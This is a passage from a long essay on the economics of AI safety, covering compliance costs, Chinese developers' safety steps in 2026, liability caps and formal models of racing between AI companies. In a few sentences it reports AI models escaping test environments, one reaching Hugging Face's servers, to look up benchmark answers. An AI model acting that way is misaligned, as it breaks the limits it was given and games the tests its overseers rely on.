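Rohit Krishnan, who writes the blog Strange Loop Canon, agrees with most of Alexander's premises but rejects his conclusion. His main objection, in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, is that compliance burdens companies through slower decisions, legal uncertainty and the loss of talented people who would rather work elsewhere, none of which is included in the cost of testing. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, but Krishnan thinks it slows the business by far more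 than that. He doesn't measure the slowdown, and he concedes that Facebook presumably finds the lawyers worth having.

His objection is easier to judge in units of time. If ten times the computing power is worth 12 to 24 months, then 2 percent is worth

log₁₀(1.02) × (12 to 24 months) ≈ 3 to 6 days.

Alexander's 1 percent estimate includes only a few days of delay. A rule that held up a model for a month would use up five to ten times as much of the lead as he allows for. His estimate is reasonable for laws that require disclosure and some testing alongside normal development, but it would be too low for a law that made companies wait for an official's approval, particularly if the lead is closer to six months than two years.

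Krishnan also distrusts the assumption that China is content to follow and concentrate on applications. Alexander had argued that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence, although DeepSeek's founder does. Krishnan answered that Beijing can redirect enormous sums once it sees an opportunity, so its present attitude is a poor basis for American policy. In April 2026 Chan still thought Chinese policymakers were not aiming for human-level AI. But by November the developer Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*.

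The two bloggers are closer on policy than this suggests. Krishnan wants to judge each rule separately, and Alexander attacks a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination because it would burden schools, hospitals and small businesses that merely use AI. Rosenblatt had made a similar complaint about a Texas bill. All three worry about broad rules on the use of AI, the area where China hopes to do best, and Alexander argues that the safety bills do not apply to ordinary users.

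If safety requires little sacrifice, that supports the case for mandates as well as the case for not worrying about them. A company that would lose 2 percent cannot plausibly warn that the law will let China take the lead in AI. Anyone who believes in a negative alignment tax has even less reason to give that warning, since on that view the law would require what is already profitable. Opponents of mandates can still object, as Krishnan does, that legislators will write the wrong rules or keep adding to them, but those objections don't depend on rivalry with China.

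### What Chinese companies did in 2026

In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot deliberately made its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, worse at hacking. It planned to release the model with open weights, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. Moonshot had noticed that hacking ability rose steadily with further training, even though nobody was trying to teach it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

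Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removals. Its test gives a model the source code of real software, such as the Linux kernel, and a short hint about a flaw, then asks it to take control of the program. The version trained without the removals succeeded on 90.5 percent of tasks within three attempts, and the released model on 81 percent. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, had managed 33.3 percent and that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent by Moonshot's count. Moonshot therefore gave up its lead over a Chinese rival on this test, but the model it released is still far better at hacking than Kimi K3.

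The sacrifice probably lost Moonshot little business. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4, and few paying customers want help breaking into the Linux kernel. Moonshot published the comparison for hacking only, so it's unclear whether the removals also reduced the model's ordinary coding ability.

Moonshot had several reasons to limit its new Kimi model's hacking ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that American and British government testers had found K3 would help with offensive hacking without pushback. In August K3 had escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. The White House had also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, which gave the company reason to avoid another scandal in Washington. A week before the launch, China proposed banning exports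 of AI that generates malware and restricting tools that find software flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The proposal came too late to explain choices Moonshot had made during training, though the company may have known it was coming.

Foreign scrutiny seems the most likely main cause, which supports the first prediction, since rivals' governments did the testing. But rivalry also set the limit on how far Moonshot went. The company says it aims not to release open weights that push the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. That standard loosens whenever an American company releases a model that is better at hacking.

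Moonshot had company. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column from December, lists what other Chinese developers had done in recent weeks:

- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model with outside evaluations of extreme risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company.
- DeepSeek hired a third party to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control.
- Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 and released its weights in stages.
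- Alibaba added safeguards to its flagship model and kept the more powerful version closed.

This is a big change for an industry that had rarely published anything on safety. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases up to mid-September, only 3.6 percent of which came with a safety report from the developer.

She credits the debates abroad and growing pressure at home. In September Beijing issued a new version of its AI safety framework that explicitly covers loss of control, and officials have since announced plans for a law covering AI's whole life cycle. Companies that expect such a law have good reason to start reporting, so regulation probably best explains Tencent's and DeepSeek's assessments. Alibaba's decision is easier to explain, since Anthropic had noted in May that Chinese developers were starting to keep their best models proprietary and that investors were worried about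 how the open ones would make money.

Thorbecke also suggests a motive that has little to do with America, which is that the Communist Party is obsessed with control and does not want autonomous machines to threaten it. Rosenblatt had made the same guess about Xi Jinping in February 2025, and hoped that Trump could use Xi's fear to make China slow down. If they are right, China would do some safety work even without a rival, but the Party would care most about failures that threaten its power.

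### The warning in *Qiushi*

The party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, gave the clearest sign of official worry on 16 November, when it published an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing, 2026). Qing warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, it might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

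The essay doesn't propose slowing down, and some readers think it gives only Qiushi's own view. A follow-up on the journal's website, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), calls for keeping AI under human control and sharing safety tools, but suggests countries begin with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief and public health.

Fear is a good explanation for the warning about survival, because Chinese officials had little need to include it if they only wanted to criticise Washington. They already had a simpler criticism. In July OpenAI disclosed that during a hacking test, two of its models had broken out of their isolated environment and into Hugging Face's servers to look for the answers. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong, 2026), a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website about who should take the blame for runaway AI, cited the incident as proof that America's market-led approach neglects safety.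 A few weeks later, K3 escaped from its own test.

Zhong treats safety as something a country can be better at than its rival, as the first prediction requires. But winning an argument about safety is much easier than being safer than a rival. Qing's essay also mixes the two, blaming unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs that have worn away trust between the great powers.

### The talks in Shenzhen

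Trump and Xi met at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen three days after the essay appeared. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but did not explain what those would be. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they also agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Thorbecke called this agreement the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation. China's account had a single line on AI, about working together to prevent security risks and keep it "always under human control".

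Both governments said publicly that they share an interest in keeping AI under control. That is a modest step, but neither prediction about rivalry accounts for it. A country gains no advantage over its rival from a failure that harms them both, so it has a reason to help prevent one even in the rival's laboratories. Chan gives a more ordinary example than runaway AI, in which a criminal could split an attack between American and Chinese models so that no single company sees enough to stop it. He suggests common safety protocols and a channel for sharing information about suspicious use.

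That kind of cooperation requires each side to show the other some of what its models can do, and the rivalry makes both reluctant to do so. Qing lists joint risk assessment among the projects that distrust has held back, and the brief public accounts of the Shenzhen meeting contain no plan to start such an assessment.

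## Losses that a company would not bear

A country has to live with all the damage from a disaster on its own soil, but the most a company can lose is everything it owns. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages it could be held liable for. Even the largest AI developers would be judgment-proof after a bad enough catastrophe, and this is the main economic objection to leaving alignment to the market.

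### The most a company can lose

Let p be the chance of a disaster, D the damage it would do, and W the most that the company responsible could lose. Then

society's expected loss = p × D,

the company's expected loss = p × min(D, W).

A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has the right incentive to prevent it while D is smaller than W, but once D is larger than W, further damage costs the company nothing. This caps L(a), the losses that alignment work saves the company, in the earlier formula for how much it will spend on that work.

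Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, works through an example. A company has a market value of $800 billion, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an event that does $5 trillion in damage. He sets W at $400 billion, because much of the company's value is goodwill and it would be bankrupt well before the claims reached $800 billion. Society's expected loss is

1/10,000 × $5 trillion = $500 million,

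but the company's is only

1/10,000 × $400 billion = $40 million.

The company therefore has 8 percent of the incentive that society would want it to have.

Real disasters show roughly where the ceiling matters. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion in damage, according to Lawfare, and Baker's company could in principle pay for all of it. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate of $16 trillion for the cost of Covid-19 to the United States, and the same company could pay for 2.5 percent of that. A start-up worth $10 billion could pay for only 8 percent of Katrina's damage. The developers with the least to lose thus have the weakest incentive to prevent disasters, although their models may be nearly as dangerous as the leaders'.

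The formula also optimistically assumes that victims can identify the developer, win in court and collect the money. In the worst case, nobody could do any of this. Trout (2024) calls existential risk an "extreme judgment-proof problem" because few if any parties could be held to account after such a catastrophe.

### How much safety the weaker incentive buys

When a company's incentive to prevent harm is 92 percent too small, its safety usually falls short by less than 92 percent because, as Baker points out, the first money spent on safety tends to do the most good. If $40 million cuts the risk from 100 in a million to 10 in a million, and another $40 million cuts it to 1 in a million, the first $40 million removes ten times as much risk as the second.

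He builds this into a second version of the example. His results fit a rule in which every $20 million of spending divides the chance of disaster by ten:

p(x) = (1/10,000) × 10^(−x/20),

where x is spending in millions of dollars. The company stops when another dollar of safety work would save it less than a dollar of its own expected losses. Society would want it to go on until another dollar saved everyone together less than a dollar.

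| | No safety spending | What the company chooses | Best for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $0 | $13.3 million | $35.2 million |
| Chance of disaster | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 46,000 | About 1 in 576,000 |
| Society's expected loss | $500 million | About $109 million | $8.7 million |

With 8 percent of the right incentive, the company spends 38 percent of the right amount and removes 78 percent of the risk. Spending the right amount would remove 98 percent. Removing 78 percent with so little incentive is a real point in the market's favour, but the remaining risk is 12.5 times as high as it should be. Society bears an extra $100 million in expected losses because the company wouldn't spend another $22 million.

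The result also depends on safety being cheap. If dividing the risk by ten cost $100 million instead of $20 million, the company's first dollar of safety work would save it only about 92 cents. It would therefore spend nothing, although the best amount for society would be about $106 million. Nobody knows what it costs to divide the risk of a badly misaligned model by ten, and Canale's experiment with planted behaviours suggested that it costs far more when developers don't know what they are looking for.

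Baker allows that companies may waste money when a rule makes them spend it. If every dollar beyond the company's own $13.3 million did half as much good, the best level of total spending in his model would rise to about $45 million, and about $17 million of expected harm would remain. Spending and harm together would come to roughly $62 million, about half the sum when the company decides for itself. An inefficient rule could therefore still be worth having here, though enough waste would cancel the benefit.

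### Ball's concession

Baker was answering Dean Ball, whom he quotes. Ball imagined a cyberattack, carried out with an Anthropic model, that did $5 trillion in damage when Anthropic was worth $800 billion. The lawsuits would bankrupt the company several times over, so Ball thinks it has little incentive to avoid such harms if doing so is costly today. Baker thinks "little" goes too far, for the reasons above, but accepts the rest of the argument.

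Ball made the general point in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, a post of 4 May 2026, about two months before he joined OpenAI. He was writing about Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding flaws in software that only a small group of organisations could use it. He thought senior officials in the Trump administration had been wrong to play down catastrophic risk, because "catastrophic tail risks are often not mitigated well by markets" or by tort liability, the law under which victims sue for damages. He called such risks classic cases where deliberate regulation is often necessary.

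This admission by a self-described regulation sceptic damages the strong version of the argument, which holds only if the market covers every important class of catastrophe. A defender of the strong version could reply that AI catastrophes are too unlikely to matter. That position is coherent, but it is a forecast about the technology, and the claim that "alignment pays" does not support it.

Ball's proposal gives a large part to private bodies under public supervision, rather than putting the government in charge (see "Policies between the market and mandates"). A software company that learns of a flaw in its product has a clear reason to fix it, whereas a government may keep the flaw secret so its spies can use it. Ball argued that a regulator with sole power to hold back models would be tempted to hoard them, and that whichever party was in office could abuse that power. He also thought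 overreaction could do much more damage than underreaction.

The ceiling on losses is also a problem for the middle version, in which government pays for research but imposes no duties. Grants can make up for missing research, but a company also has to decide when to release a model. Suppose that releasing one now instead of next year would be worth $3 billion to the company and its customers combined, but would carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $5 trillion disaster. Society's expected loss is $5 billion, so the release should wait. But the company's own expected loss is only $400 million, so it will probably release the model now, and a research grant wouldn't change that.

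### Research that helps competitors

Even a company that could pay for any disaster would have a reason to spend too little on alignment research. Each company bears the full cost of its research while competitors capture much of the benefit, according to a blog post from LawAI, a legal research institute.

Suppose a new method for detecting hidden behaviour would cost $50 million to develop and would be worth $20 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $100 million, twice the cost, but any one of them would lose $30 million by paying for it alone. With n developers that each gain b, the method is worth having if

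n × b > cost,

but a single company will pay only if

b > cost.

The company could keep the method secret and use it to sell more of its own product. That might raise b enough to justify the work, but the other four developers' models would stay as dangerous as before. Patents and trade secrets are a reasonable way to reward research when secrecy only makes a few gadgets more expensive, but they work poorly when the danger comes from whichever developer doesn't have the method.

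Companies give away some of their alignment research, as OpenAI did with its InstructGPT method and Anthropic with Petri. Publishing helps a company recruit researchers. It also helps protect the company's staff and customers, who would be among the victims if a competitor's model caused a catastrophe. But that protection is a small share of the total benefit, so it reduces the shortfall without eliminating it.

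Countries face the same problem on a larger scale, because people everywhere benefit when one country reduces the risk of extinction. In a text that the Australian Treasury (2026) published in May, Andrew Leigh, an economist and government minister, listed this among the reasons existing institutions are likely to underinvest. He added that competition rewards capability more than safety.

Outside funding can also fail to solve the problem. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, describes commercial incentives as holding a company's safety effort near a certain level. If outsiders do work that the company would have done anyway, the company can cut its own effort, leaving the total about the same. According to the post, ambitious research that companies aren't doing is likely to achieve more, as are changes in policy. On this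 view, Rosenblatt's proposed subsidies would do the most good if they funded the research with the weakest commercial case.

### What society should be willing to pay

Baker's example is a $5 trillion cyberattack. The economist Charles Jones of Stanford asked what it would be worth to avoid the death of everyone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value that American agencies place on a life when they write safety rules, which is about $10 million. On that basis it is worth

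1% × $10 million = $100,000

per person to remove a 1 percent chance of death. This is more than a year of American GDP per person. He compares it with Covid-19, when the country gave up almost 4 percent of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

How much to spend also depends on what the spending achieves. In Jones's model, society divides its income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which either happens or doesn't at the end of a fixed period. If s is the share of income that goes on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

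s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured as a multiple of yearly consumption, about 180 for an average American. If effectiveness is 0.01, a deliberately low guess, and the risk is 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

The full model lets effectiveness change with the amount spent. Its baseline assumptions are:

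- a 1 percent risk of extinction if nobody spends anything, with ten years to reduce it;
- half of that risk can be removed, however much people spend;
- spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part;
- future generations count for nothing.

Under these assumptions, the United States should spend 15.8 percent of its GDP in each of the ten years. Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

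| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk can be removed | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count as much as one more generation | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing a random value for each of the main assumptions from a range. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent. The zeros came from runs where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In his model, if the other baseline assumptions hold, a person who puts the risk of extinction below about a quarter of one percent should want to spend nothing.

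These are guesses about quantities that nobody has measured, and Jones chose the ranges himself. In his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York praised the paper's boldness but stressed the huge uncertainty about its parameters. The weakest parameter is probably the effectiveness of spending. There is no evidence about what a year's GDP, about $30 trillion, would do for AI safety, or whether there are enough researchers to spend even a hundredth of it well. Jones's results also cover any way of reducing the risk, including defences against engineered viruses, so they are not a budget for alignment.

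The conclusion that current spending is too low is better supported than any of the percentages. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that the right figure was at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The case for spending more does not depend on caring about the distant future. Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more to prevent catastrophes in general.

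In an earlier paper, Jones found that fairly large risks from AI could be worth taking if it also made people live longer. A reader could accept everything in the 2025 paper and still want AI developed as fast as possible, with heavy spending on safety.

By Jones's figures, the cap on a company's losses weakens its incentive to prevent a disaster far more when the disaster is extinction. At $100,000 each, about 340 million Americans should be willing to pay $34 trillion to remove a 1 percent risk. Baker's company, with $400 billion to lose, should be willing to pay $4 billion. That is less than one eight-thousandth of the right incentive, compared with about a twelfth in the cyberattack example. Jones ends by noting the "huge externalities" of what AI companies do, and thinks the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient.

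### Founders and staff would die too

On extinction, defenders of the market can answer that the people who run AI companies don't want to die. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil agreed that destroying the world would be bad for the person who did it, but said that person wouldn't feel the full loss of eight billion people and all future civilisation.

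A rough calculation supports him. If a company has 5,000 employees and each life is worth $10 million, a 1 percent risk to all of them adds $500 million to the $4 billion the company stood to lose. Even if the employees valued their own lives at $1 billion each, the risk would add $50 billion, still tiny next to $34 trillion.

*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economics teacher, discusses Smith's example of an earthquake in a distant country. Smith thought a man would lie awake if he expected to lose his little finger tomorrow, but would sleep soundly after the ruin of millions of strangers. He also thought conscience would stop almost anyone from sacrificing those strangers to save the finger. Conscience is probably a better hope than self-interest here too. Jan Leike's nervous memo at Anthropic, and the training that followed it, suggest that worried staff can change what a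 company does.

But the same people also stand to gain a lot. A founder may expect wealth, fame and medical advances that would extend his life. People who think the danger is small are also more likely to start an AI company. And many founders believe that somebody else will build the technology if they don't, in which case stopping would hardly reduce the danger to themselves (see "How racing changes the choice to spend on safety").

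Events at Anthropic in September 2026 show that personal fear can be a weak restraint. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that a researcher quit after warning that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives", and that one of his colleagues then put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10 percent. That estimate is ten times Jones's baseline, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

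Investors are no more likely to supply the missing incentive. *Semafor* wondered how the lawyers would describe the end of civilisation as a risk to shareholders. A share price can reflect the risk of lawsuits, regulation or losing a customer, but it can't reflect the risk of extinction, because a shareholder who sold before the end of the world would be left with money as worthless as the shares.

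### Reputation and bankruptcy

A company can lose customers long before it runs out of money, so concern for its reputation might make it careful even where the courts would not. *Who Pays?*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS on AI-powered cyberattacks, finds that small attacks cause small, brief dips in the victim's share price and major ones cause large, lasting falls. A developer whose model helped the attackers might suffer less than the victim, particularly if nobody could tell which model they had used.

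Let G be the business that a company loses because of an accident, on top of the damages. Its expected loss becomes

p × min(D + G, W).

If an accident does $50 billion in damage and drives away customers worth $200 billion, the company loses $250 billion, five times the damage, and has more than enough reason to prevent it. In the $5 trillion cyberattack, losing customers makes no difference because the company has already lost everything. Reputation therefore gives companies a strong reason to prevent mid-sized accidents but no added reason to prevent the largest. This incentive is also weaker for accidents further in the future, which Greenfield and Partnoy, in *Discounted Externalities*, argue that companies give less weight than society would. If a company discounts the future at 10 percent a year and society at 3 percent, a $1 billion loss ten years from now counts as $386 million for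 the company and $744 million for society.

### Small accidents as warnings

If small accidents come first, companies and governments can learn from them before anything terrible happens. This is close to Rinehart's argument, and events in 2026 gave it some support. Ball says Mythos helped persuade David Sacks that a model with dangerous new abilities should not be released to the public as soon as it is ready. According to the forum post about equilibrium, commercial incentives and awareness of risk have come to matter far more since incidents such as OpenAI's models escaping into Hugging Face's servers.

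How much warning to expect depends on how the failures happen. If small accidents are r times as common as catastrophes and occur independently of them, the chance that a small one comes first is

r / (1 + r).

If there are 30 small accidents for each catastrophe, the chance that a small accident comes first and serves as a warning is about 97 percent. Ordinary unreliability probably follows this pattern, because an agent that makes large mistakes will make many small ones too. A model that behaves well until it has a good chance to misbehave would give fewer warnings. If a small accident exposed it only half as often as it caused a catastrophe, the chance of a warning would be one in three.

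A warning also helps only if it leads a company to fix the right problem, and the company might train away only the behaviour that made the news. Weil, writing for LawAI, thinks the courts could deal with part of this. He accepts that existing tort law does too little to deter very large harms, but argues that judges and legislators could adjust it.

However, stronger liability could lead to fewer warnings. Ketan Ramakrishnan, writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that the prospect of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new, poorly understood risks, although society relies heavily on those developers to find them. If a company searched a model for hidden behaviours and found something alarming, it might have to delay the product. If it released the model anyway, victims could use the results against it in court.

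## How racing changes the choice to spend on safety

Delaying a product costs a company more when a rival is about to release a similar one. Two companies might both prefer to spend another six months on testing, but one that waits alone may lose its customers without making the world much safer. A race can therefore leave every developer less careful than it wants to be. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of this problem since at least 2013, including many in 2026. Most of these models assume that safety slows a developer down, which Rosenblatt disputes.

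### The race to the precipice

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, under four rules:

1. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.
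4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 each thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters much more than risk-taking, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

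In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The team stops cutting when the two effects balance:

s × e / μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ / (e × n).

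If that comes to more than 1, the teams choose total safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
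| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

No team in this model wants a disaster, but five hostile teams that know nothing about capabilities still settle on a safety level of 0.4, because a team that took more care would probably lose to one that took less. Reducing enmity between the teams always lowers the risk of disaster.

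Adding teams usually raises the risk, but a larger field can be safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. Only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and a weak team is unlikely to win against four others.

Surprisingly, the race is safer when teams don't know one another's capability. When they do, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead takes only 30 percent of full precautions, because taking more would tempt the second team to cut corners and overtake it. Without that knowledge, no team can find out that the race is close.

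That conclusion depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck, so that a small lead might improve a country's chances only slightly. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may cut corners if they find they are close, or relax if they find they are far apart. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect is larger unless a small lead nearly decides the race, so a race is usually less dangerous when capabilities are public than when they are private. Their example is the atomic bomb, which the United States rushed to build partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

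### Racing at an expected loss

In Armstrong's model, a team has nothing to gain by staying out of the race. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, asked whether companies would keep racing even if they expected to regret it. They assume that the first company to build general AI, which matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, wins something enormously valuable. They also assume that general AI might cause a catastrophe that hurts everyone, and that whatever a company spends on speed it cannot spend on safety.

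If more companies split a fixed stock of chips and researchers, each has more rivals to beat and puts a larger share of its resources into speed. General AI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Above a critical number of companies, they race even though building general AI has a negative expected value for the company that succeeds. The reason, Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, is that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

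Some invented figures show how this can happen. Five companies compete for a prize of $100 billion, and a catastrophe would cost each of them $200 billion. The chance of catastrophe is 40 percent if all five race and 36 percent if one drops out. Even the winner can expect to lose money:

0.6 × $100 billion − 0.4 × $200 billion = −$20 billion.

But a company deciding whether to drop out compares two other numbers. If it races, it has a one in five chance of the prize, so it expects

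0.6 × 1/5 × $100 billion − 0.4 × $200 billion = −$68 billion.

If it drops out, it expects

−0.36 × $200 billion = −$72 billion.

It races, and so do the other four, although all of them would be better off if nobody did.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the size of the catastrophe has no deterrent effect at all, because every player suffers the same loss whatever it decides. That is right only if one company's choice doesn't change the chance of catastrophe. In the example, dropping out lowers that chance by four percentage points, so a company would quit if it stood to lose more than $300 billion. Few companies have that much to lose, so the cap on losses weakens their caution here too.

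In the Chicago model, splitting the industry between more companies makes general AI more dangerous. Giving each company more resources always brings general AI sooner, but its effect on safety depends on how many companies there are. When there are few, more resources can make general AI safer, because a company with more chips can use them for safety work as well as speed. Above a critical number of companies, more resources increase the danger. A limit on computing power might therefore reduce the danger in an industry with many companies but increase it in one with few.

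Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found two other ways to make the race safer. If one company can convince its rivals that it has committed to a slower, safer approach, they should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. A publicly funded developer that put safety ahead of speed could have a similar effect. This may explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions on the race, since a rule that binds everyone would relieve them of pressure they can't escape alone.

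### How much racing might matter

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has tried to quantify the problem in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The paper considers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use to make AI more capable. Another month of delay usually reduces the danger because it gives safety researchers more time. The companies stop slowing down when another month would no longer reduce the danger enough to be worth the wait.

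If one rule bound all the companies, they would accept another month whenever it reduced the danger by at least r, the monthly rate at which they discount the future. A company in a race demands a reduction of

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

N is the number of companies, κ is how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term is larger than r because each company counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The rest comes from the chance to take the prize from another company. With three companies, r at 0.25 percent, κ at 7.5 percent and π at one half, the sum is about 8.3 percent, which is 33 times what the companies would require under a common rule.

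| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

The top row is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that the companies would race at that speed. The calculation shows how much a common rule could achieve if the danger were that large, but it isn't evidence that the danger is that large. In the bottom row, companies use less than a thousandth of their computing power for capability research, a limit no government is likely to impose.

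Gan's model leaves out the money companies earn from customers during the race, which is a more important limitation for the argument about markets. A company in the model can't win business by being safer, so the result is weak evidence about whether markets could reward alignment.

### When safety helps a company compete

Robert Trager, a political scientist, and two co-authors allowed for this possibility. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, have each developer divide its computing power between performance and safety. Performance decides who is likely to win, and

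safety = A × (computing spent on safety)^α × performance^(−θ).

Safety here means the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, A is how productive its safety research is, and α is how quickly that research improves with more computing. The safety tax, θ, is positive when a more powerful system is harder to make safe. It is negative when performance and safety rise together, which might happen if customers will buy only safe systems. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, since few people would buy one that drove well but crashed often.

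A developer that doubles its computing for both purposes multiplies its safety by

2^(α − θβ),

where β is how quickly performance improves with computing. If α and β are both one half, safety rises by 68 percent when θ is −0.5 and by 19 percent when θ is 0.5, but falls by 16 percent when θ is 1.5. Safety can thus keep up with performance even when there is a modest tax.

The tax also determines whether evenly matched rivals are safer. When θ is low, developers with similar capabilities both stay safe, and one that falls far behind is more likely to neglect safety. When θ is high, a close race is more dangerous, and a developer with a comfortable lead can be careful. Jensen and colleagues checked these results by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of values, but did not prove that they always hold.

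They note a complication in their example of cars. A manufacturer might improve both the safety and the performance of its software, then let the car drive itself in cities as well as on motorways. Customers get a more useful car but lose some of the added safety.

When safety improves, companies may respond by taking more risk, which economists call risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces an interactive version of another model by Trager and colleagues, describes a scenario in which alignment researchers make a breakthrough and share it with every company. A few years later, AI is as dangerous as before because the companies have used the breakthrough to build riskier systems. In Gan's model, the effect is partial. When he raised every company's spending on safety from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the companies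 raised their spending on capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe fell only from 75 to 54 percent.

Risk compensation is weaker when companies are already going as fast as they can, because they can't respond to safer AI by speeding up. But it complicates Rosenblatt's hope that research will make AI safer by lowering the alignment tax, since a lower tax can also let companies race faster.

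### An illustration with two companies

A simple example shows when racing helps and when it hurts. All its figures are invented. Companies A and B sell competing models, and customers judge each model by a score:

score = capability − tax × safety.

Both companies have a capability of 50. Safety runs from 0 to 10, and each company would choose 6 if it had no rival. Moving d points away from 6 costs a company $5d² million, because extra safety requires more researchers and reduced safety brings lawsuits and resignations. A company gains $40 million, at its rival's expense, for each point by which its score exceeds the rival's.

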